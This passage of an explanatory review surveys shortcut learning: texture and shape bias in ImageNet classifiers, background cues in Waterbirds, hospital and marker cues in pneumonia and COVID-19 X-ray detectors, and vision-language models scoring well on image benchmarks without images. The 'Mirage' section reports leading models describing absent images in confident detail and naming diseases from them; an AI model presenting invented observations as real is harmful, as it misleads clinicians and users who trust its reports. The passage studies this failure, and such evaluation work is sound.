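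New variants of existing items can avoid this problem. *MERGE* (2025) creates versions of NLI items that differ only by small replacements of expressions, and counts an item as solved only if the model is right on a required share of its versions. When that share was above about 60%, scores were generally lower than on the original items across models and datasets. This means that a model got some original items right but failed more than 40% of their versions. The result shows that the model's success on those items depended on details of wording that should not have mattered, although, unlike HANS, it does not identify which cue the model used.

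## Texture and background cues in image classifiers

A photograph of a cat usually contains several cues for "cat", such as the animal's outline, its fur and the sofa it is lying on. Accuracy on an i.i.d. test does not show which cues a network relies on. Until the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition, relied mainly on the outline. They thought that the early layers of a CNN detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects. Most of the evidence for and against this view comes from networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

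### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested CNNs on photographs of objects that they had turned into black silhouettes and line drawings to remove the texture. The networks' accuracy fell much further than people's. This was weak evidence that the networks needed texture, because networks often do badly on any picture that looks unlike their training data.

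The researchers therefore used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture indicate different classes. One of these cue-conflict images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with fifty layers, assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

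The experiment used 1,280 images made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, with 80 images for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and car. Four CNNs had recognised all the source pictures correctly, so their wrong answers could not be due to source pictures that were too hard for them. Ten of the study's 97 observers took part in this experiment, which was one of nine. They saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

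The score, called shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images where the answer matched the shape's category, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number where it matched the texture's category. Answers that matched neither are not counted.

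| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can recognise objects from small details alone. They built BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that examine an image only through small patches. A BagNet computes a score for each category from each patch separately and then averages the scores:

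$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here, $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches, $f(x_p)$ is the list of features the network extracts from it, and $w_c$ holds the weights for category $c$. The formula does not include the patches' positions, so a BagNet cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from images of 224 by 224, ranked the correct category among its top five for 87.6% of the test images. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9% on this measure, known as top-5 accuracy. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the BagNet reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. A BagNet is in effect a cue-only baseline for ImageNet, and its high score means that a network can do well on the benchmark without recognising whole shapes.

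The scores for individual patches also show which details help the classifier. The most useful patches for identifying the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up like a trophy. The fingers are an unintended cue, like the photographer's tag on the horse pictures.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary CNNs classify ImageNet images the way BagNets do, and found that the similarity varied between networks. When they scrambled images with a method that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder. They also masked several parts of an image, separately and together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart contributed almost independently to the score, as they do in a BagNet. Deeper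 and more accurate networks combined distant parts more.

A small patch can contain local shapes as well as texture. BagNets, for example, used beaks, eyes and legs. Evidence that a network relies on small details is therefore not enough to show that it relies on texture.

### Training on stylised photographs

If networks rely on texture because it helps predict ImageNet categories, training on a dataset where texture is useless should produce a different network. Geirhos and colleagues created such a dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The outlines mostly survive, but the surface patterns no longer indicate the category. A BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

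A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training images and the cue-conflict images, so the network could not have exploited the quirks of one method in the test.

The network trained on stylised images also generalised better to the other kind of picture. It reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, which it had never trained on, whereas the network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised ones. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%.

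Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet, not from CNNs themselves, and suggested that the networks were using texture as a shortcut. They also argued that relying on shape makes a network more robust, because the network trained on stylised images performed better under most kinds of distortion, though not under blur.

### Objections to the images and the response screen

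Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the design of the cue-conflict experiment.

Their first objection is that style transfer carries over colour and small shapes as well as texture. An image that combines the shape of an aeroplane with a texture made of clocks, for example, can contain recognisable pieces of clock. A network that labels the image "clock" might therefore be using these small shapes.

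The second objection is that style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, so the texture fills a larger area than the object does. A CNN that adds up evidence across the image would then favour the texture, even if it had no preference between the two cues. Two other experiments support it. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the outline of one object with the texture of another and left the background white, and the CNNs showed less texture bias. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict images and tested 86 networks. The networks' shape bias rose substantially, about as much as it does after training on stylised images. The networks had not changed, so the original score depended partly on how much of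 the picture the texture covered.

The third objection is that participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes, especially when they were unsure. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues had asked another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. This could mean that people find shape hard to ignore, or that they could not recognise the textures.

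Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they could not identify the textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also argued that tests with conflicting cues do not measure which cue a network relies on in ordinary photographs, because the network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two disagree, even if it normally depends on the other. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

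Cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, weakened texture. Converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. The test used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and the 20 human participants chose from written names instead of icons.

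The table gives each model's remaining accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original pictures. It includes two versions of ResNet-50, one with basic training and one with a modern training recipe. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and can combine information from any of them at each layer. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions.

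| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. With basic training, it kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when shuffling pieces of the image broke up the local shapes. Shuffling leaves the surface patterns inside each piece intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost less accuracy. Better training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after shuffling, so the weakness does not come from the design alone. Some other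 CNNs remained just as dependent on local shape, including EfficientNet, which kept 24%.

The comparison between 80% and 28% is uneven because the two treatments differ in strength. The researchers measured that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling on the finer grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could mislead a network by themselves.

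Most of the 800 photographs were also probably unusually easy, because they were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the remaining accuracy averaged 62% after smoothing the texture and 24% after disrupting local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories, but smoothing reduced accuracy much more than the first test suggests.

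The balance between cues also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical models relied more on colour, while the aerial and satellite models relied more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as farmland that have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline.

### When a ratio hides poor recognition

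Kim and colleagues object to the shape-bias score itself. If one model recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, and another recognises 80% and 20%, both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises ten times as many of each. A model's shape bias can also rise only because it has become worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues also criticise how researchers counted the networks' answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 categories, but the cue-conflict test considers only 16 broader ones. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes the answer "cat". When they counted the first choice among all the categories, CNNs recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the images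 seemed hard for both people and networks. The low figures mean that a CNN's shape bias is based on only the minority of images whose shape or texture it recognised.

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and appear as white contours on a black background. Ten others have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while CNNs recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

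The new score uses the position of the correct category in the network's full ranking:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct category for image $i$. A correct category ranked first counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. The researchers calculate this sensitivity separately for shape and texture, so a model can score high on both or low on both. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two gives the model's relative preference for that cue.

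On this test, a ResNet-50 with basic training had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The two tests also gave different results for adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. This training strongly increased shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but on the new test it did not make the networks better at using shape. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so it is not clear that making a network rely less on texture improves it.

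The replacement also has weaknesses. The shapes and textures come from different categories, so the preference of 0.49 depends partly on how easy the chosen categories are. The cues never conflict, so the test cannot show which one a network would follow if they did. Kim and colleagues support their test by showing that it detects a stronger shape preference in networks trained with methods that should encourage one, but this evidence depends on those methods having worked as expected.

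### Recognising the whole from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that directly measures whether a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts, which none of the tests above do. They used an image generator to create pairs of pictures, with each pair made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network that only counts local details would have the same evidence for both pictures.

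The set has 72 such pairs, covering nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, so random guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

| Network | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets, three patch sizes | 1% to 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
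| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8% |

A network might have used the new details that appear where the pieces meet instead of the overall arrangement. BagNets are a useful control for this because they can detect such details, and they failed almost completely.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised shape bias a great deal but had little or no effect on the score in this test, and adversarial training had the same result. A network can therefore shift from texture to shape on the cue-conflict test without becoming much better at recognising whole shapes, since it may only have become less responsive to texture.

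To examine how the successful networks combine the pieces, Doshi and colleagues then blocked communication between distant patches in DINOv2, one layer at a time. When each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, especially if the restriction applied to a middle layer. Blocking nearby patches instead had little effect. These results support the claim that DINOv2 recognises the animals by relating distant parts of the picture.

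ResNet-50's score corresponds to 12 of the 72 pairs and the labelled ViT's to 17, a difference of only five pairs. The pictures also look like paintings, which may favour networks trained on more varied images.

### Current transformers and vision-language models

The labelled ViT and SigLIP are transformers of similar size and have similar accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but they scored 23.6% and 77.8% on the animal pairs, so a transformer design alone does not produce good recognition of whole shapes. Burgert and colleagues similarly found that their ordinary ViT resembled the ResNet-50 with modern training, while CLIP came closest to people. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Training on images with text, or on large image collections without labels, seems to matter more than the choice between a CNN and a transformer.

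Vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer questions about images in text, sometimes correctly even when no image is supplied. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested three of these models on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which the elements of a scene form a larger abstract shape. People recognise such shapes easily. Although the prompt told the models to look for the hidden shape, GPT-4o found it in 15.2% of the images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how well the vision-language models of 2026 recognise shapes.

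CLIP also did poorly on IllusionBench, scoring about 15% to 17%, despite its nearly human results when Burgert and colleagues shuffled ordinary photographs. A shuffled photograph of a dog still contains recognisable parts of a dog, whereas the hidden shapes in IllusionBench are made up of unrelated objects.

Lu and colleagues obtained better results by training a network on images that began blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, like an infant's vision, and gradually became clearer. They based this progression on a review of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached a shape bias of 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the dataset. A version trained on ImageNet found 36.2% of the hidden shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images.

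The order of the images mattered, because showing the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order produced less shape bias. Lu and colleagues also found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. A version with a shape bias of 0.83 was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, but a milder version with a shape bias of 0.70 was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

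### What remains of the texture claim

Some of the original claim holds up. CNNs trained on ImageNet choose texture more often than shape on cue-conflict images, even in Kim and colleagues' stricter count, where the CNNs recognised 21% of the textures and 4% of the shapes. BagNets reach high accuracy on ImageNet using only small patches, and ResNet-50 is poor at recognising animals from the arrangement of their parts.

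The claim that CNNs recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture is less well supported. ResNet-50 lost more accuracy when researchers disrupted local shapes than when they smoothed textures, though the two treatments were not equally strong. Much of the supposed texture in the cue-conflict experiment may have been small pieces of shape. "ResNet-50 relies on local details more than people do" fits the evidence better than "ResNet-50 relies on texture". The 22% figure does not measure how much of ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs comes from shape.

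The two papers disagree less about the cause of texture bias than their opposite titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data. Burgert and colleagues also cite a 2025 study, led by Paul Gavrikov and co-written by Geirhos, as evidence that vision-language models use shape in a more human way. The link between shape bias and robustness is also less certain than it first seemed. Burgert and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues in which training on stylised images appeared to improve robustness for reasons other than shape bias.

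### Birds on the wrong background

Backgrounds are easier to study than textures because researchers can cut an object out and place it somewhere else. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto scenes from another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background in the training data, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the test data, only half do.

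The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four. An average over the training distribution would hide poor accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds, because these make up only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 on several versions of this dataset and tested each network on the usual pictures and on pictures of the birds against plain grey.

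| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, usual test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with a matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% with a matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% with a matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it did worse than guessing on at least one mismatched group. Yet it classified the same kinds of bird almost perfectly when the background was removed. The researchers changed only the pictures, so the network must already have been able to tell the birds apart when it scored poorly on the pictures with backgrounds.

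A low worst-group score is not enough to identify a shortcut, as the last row shows. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, but it scored about the same on the usual pictures as the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds. The unfamiliar scenery was probably enough to lower its accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found out how the background overrides the bird. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

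$$s_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from image $x$, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the last layer's adjustable weights and bias for category $c$, and $s_c$ is the category's score. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and the bird alone. When a waterbird appears on land, the bird and the background raise the scores of different categories, and the background can determine the classifier's answer if its features have larger weights.

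Deep Feature Reweighting leaves the earlier layers unchanged and retrains only the last one, using a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common, so the background no longer predicts the label. This greatly improved accuracy on the hard groups and matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks, with much less computation. Because the earlier layers did not change, their features must already have contained the information about the birds. On large networks trained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer also reduced reliance on background and texture.

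Kirichenko and colleagues also tested smaller networks with no earlier training, because the networks pretrained on ImageNet might have learned about birds before they saw Waterbirds. The Waterbirds results would then show little about what a network learns when a shortcut is available from the start. The researchers trained the smaller networks on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple digit appears above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the complex feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

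Kirichenko and colleagues also found that when the digit always matched the label and the other half of the image was a photograph of a car or truck, retraining the last layer could no longer recover the complex feature with high accuracy. Networks can therefore fail to learn an intended feature properly if the shortcut is both perfectly reliable and much simpler. Retraining the last layer can change how a network uses the features from its earlier layers, but it cannot add missing ones. They note that Hermann and Lampinen had also found artificial cases in 2020 where networks failed to represent useful features.

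The method also requires someone to identify the shortcut and collect examples where the shortcut fails. This is simple when researchers have pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* questions whether the method is enough and also considers ISIC Skin, a collection of real medical images in which nobody chose the unintended cues in advance.

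## Medical image tests passed without reading the disease

An X-ray image contains traces of the scanner's make, the patient's position and the marker used to label left and right. Hospitals that differ in these details often also differ in how many of their patients have a given disease, so a network can use the traces as cues for the disease.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's disease rate

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, asked whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital also does so at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays. Part of the difference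 arose because most Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained the same kind of CNN on NIH pictures, on Mount Sinai pictures, and on both. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network scores a random picture with pneumonia higher than a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

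| Training pictures | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on the two hospitals separately. The pooled test also compares pictures from different hospitals, and those comparisons are easy because about 91% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the pictures without pneumonia came from NIH. A cue-only baseline, which ranks patients using just their hospital's pneumonia rate, scores 0.861 on the pooled test. That is higher than any network in the table scored within a single hospital.

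To use this cue, a network has to recognise the hospital from the picture. Zech and colleagues trained a separate CNN to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH test pictures and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The regions that influenced its predictions often included a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the marker would not solve the problem. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

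Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove such cues either. Another CNN correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department was a cue for the disease.

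These results show that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues tested whether it did by assembling five new training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
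|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the pooled score rose but the scores in Indiana did not. They seem to have fallen, though this is less certain because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Mixing data from different hospitals is not harmful in itself. In the first experiment, the network trained on both sources scored highest of the three in Indiana, although that comparison depends on the same 39 cases.

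### COVID-19 detectors and the source of the pictures

In 2020 several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. DeGrave et al. call this worst-case confounding.

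DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of the kind used to train networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It had 408 positive images, mostly cut out of figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For comparison, they built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to have fewer accidental differences between positive and negative images. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on one dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the other dataset. For networks trained on the other dataset, the figures were 0.995 and 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second. Taking both positive and negative images from one region had not prevented the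 problem.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed just as large a drop, so network size did not explain it. The drop might also have come from a difference in severity, if the published images showed severe disease while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. However, it remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

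The researchers used two methods to find the cues. Heat maps showed that the networks sometimes responded to the lungs, but also to side markers, arrows, the corners of the picture and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained an image generator to turn negative pictures into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generator changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the edges of the picture.

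Finally, they edited the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with the photographer's tag. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative patient. This raised the network's estimated odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. The positive patient's odds fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1, so the network still classified that X-ray as positive. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

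DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The edited pictures show that the markers mattered, but the size of the drop is a less reliable measure of how much, because unfamiliar pictures can lower accuracy even without a shortcut. This happened to the network trained on birds against grey backgrounds. An external test can also miss a shortcut. The networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too, so if COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both the training and new hospitals, a network that relies on sex will seem to pass the test.

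Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to test whether a single image property, such as sharpness, separates positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts based on properties that were not tested. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models. Patients were probably at little risk, since DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of the models he studied was rare or nonexistent.

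### Questions about images that are missing

Newer medical systems are often vision-language models, and the questions they answer can contain cues to the answer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem arose earlier in general visual question answering. On one early multiple-choice benchmark, models given only the question and the options were competitive with models also given the image. In 2017, a revised benchmark, VQA v2, paired each question with two similar images that lead to different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can be right at most once.

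In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how leading models from 2025 respond when an image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without the images. On average, the models described the absent image in detail and with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, which the paper calls a mirage. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this rate to 90–100% for most models. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of absent medical image, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis, so a failed upload could produce a false alarm.

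They then ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions. The other three were MMMU-Pro, which covers thirty academic subjects, and two benchmarks about videos. The prompts were the same in both conditions, including the instruction to answer from the image. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averaged over the models, the share of accuracy kept ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

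These scores do not show that a model ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that.

They also trained a text-only "super-guesser" on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. The super-guesser was a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with only 3 billion weights. On a held-out test set, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so the base model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

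The super-guesser is a baseline that uses only textual cues, much like the hypothesis-only classifiers in natural-language inference. It was trained on questions from the same benchmark, so it could have learned how the benchmark's makers phrase right and wrong options. Because a model can score very high on this benchmark without reading any X-rays, the comparison with radiologists does not show who reads them better, and the score cannot be used to claim that a model has matched radiologists. The result does not establish that the larger models used the same cues.

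### What the mirage score leaves out

Asadi and colleagues summarise the comparison with a "mirage score", which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. This ratio does not allow for lucky guesses. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without images, $a_1$ the accuracy with them and $c$ the accuracy from guessing, the original score $M$ and a corrected version $M_c$ are:

$$M = \frac{a_0}{a_1}, \qquad M_c = \frac{a_0 - c}{a_1 - c}$$

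Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without images and 80% with them. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75%. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right, so the corrected score subtracts 25 points from both accuracies, giving 35/55, or 64%. The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50% right. A model that is right 75% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67% and a corrected score of zero.

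Asadi and colleagues also published how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The corrected scores below assume five options for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
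| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

All nine results without images are well above chance, so the main finding still holds after the correction, but the effect is smaller and varies more between models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. The counts also conflict with the study's claim that models always scored higher without images than the number of points they gained from them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them, and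 on MedXpertQA-MM the gain was also slightly larger than the score without images. The counts come from a later part of the study, so a separate run could explain the difference.

### Telling the model to guess

Researchers who want to remove questions that need no image often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

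They propose that the instruction makes the model more cautious, so it reasons only from what the question explicitly states. When the model proceeds as though it had an image, they think, it also uses less obvious patterns in how a benchmark's questions and answers fit together. Another experiment gave some support for the role of these patterns: Gemini 3 Pro's score without images was higher when the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that the model had learned something about these benchmarks during training.

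The two-mode explanation is still a hypothesis, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. They compared the modes in only one model, and the added instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its answer, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Whether or not the explanation is correct, a low score from a model told to guess does not show that a question requires the image.

### Removing the questions that need no image

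Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a particular group of models. Each model first answers the benchmark without images. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions with images. The filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions before → after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
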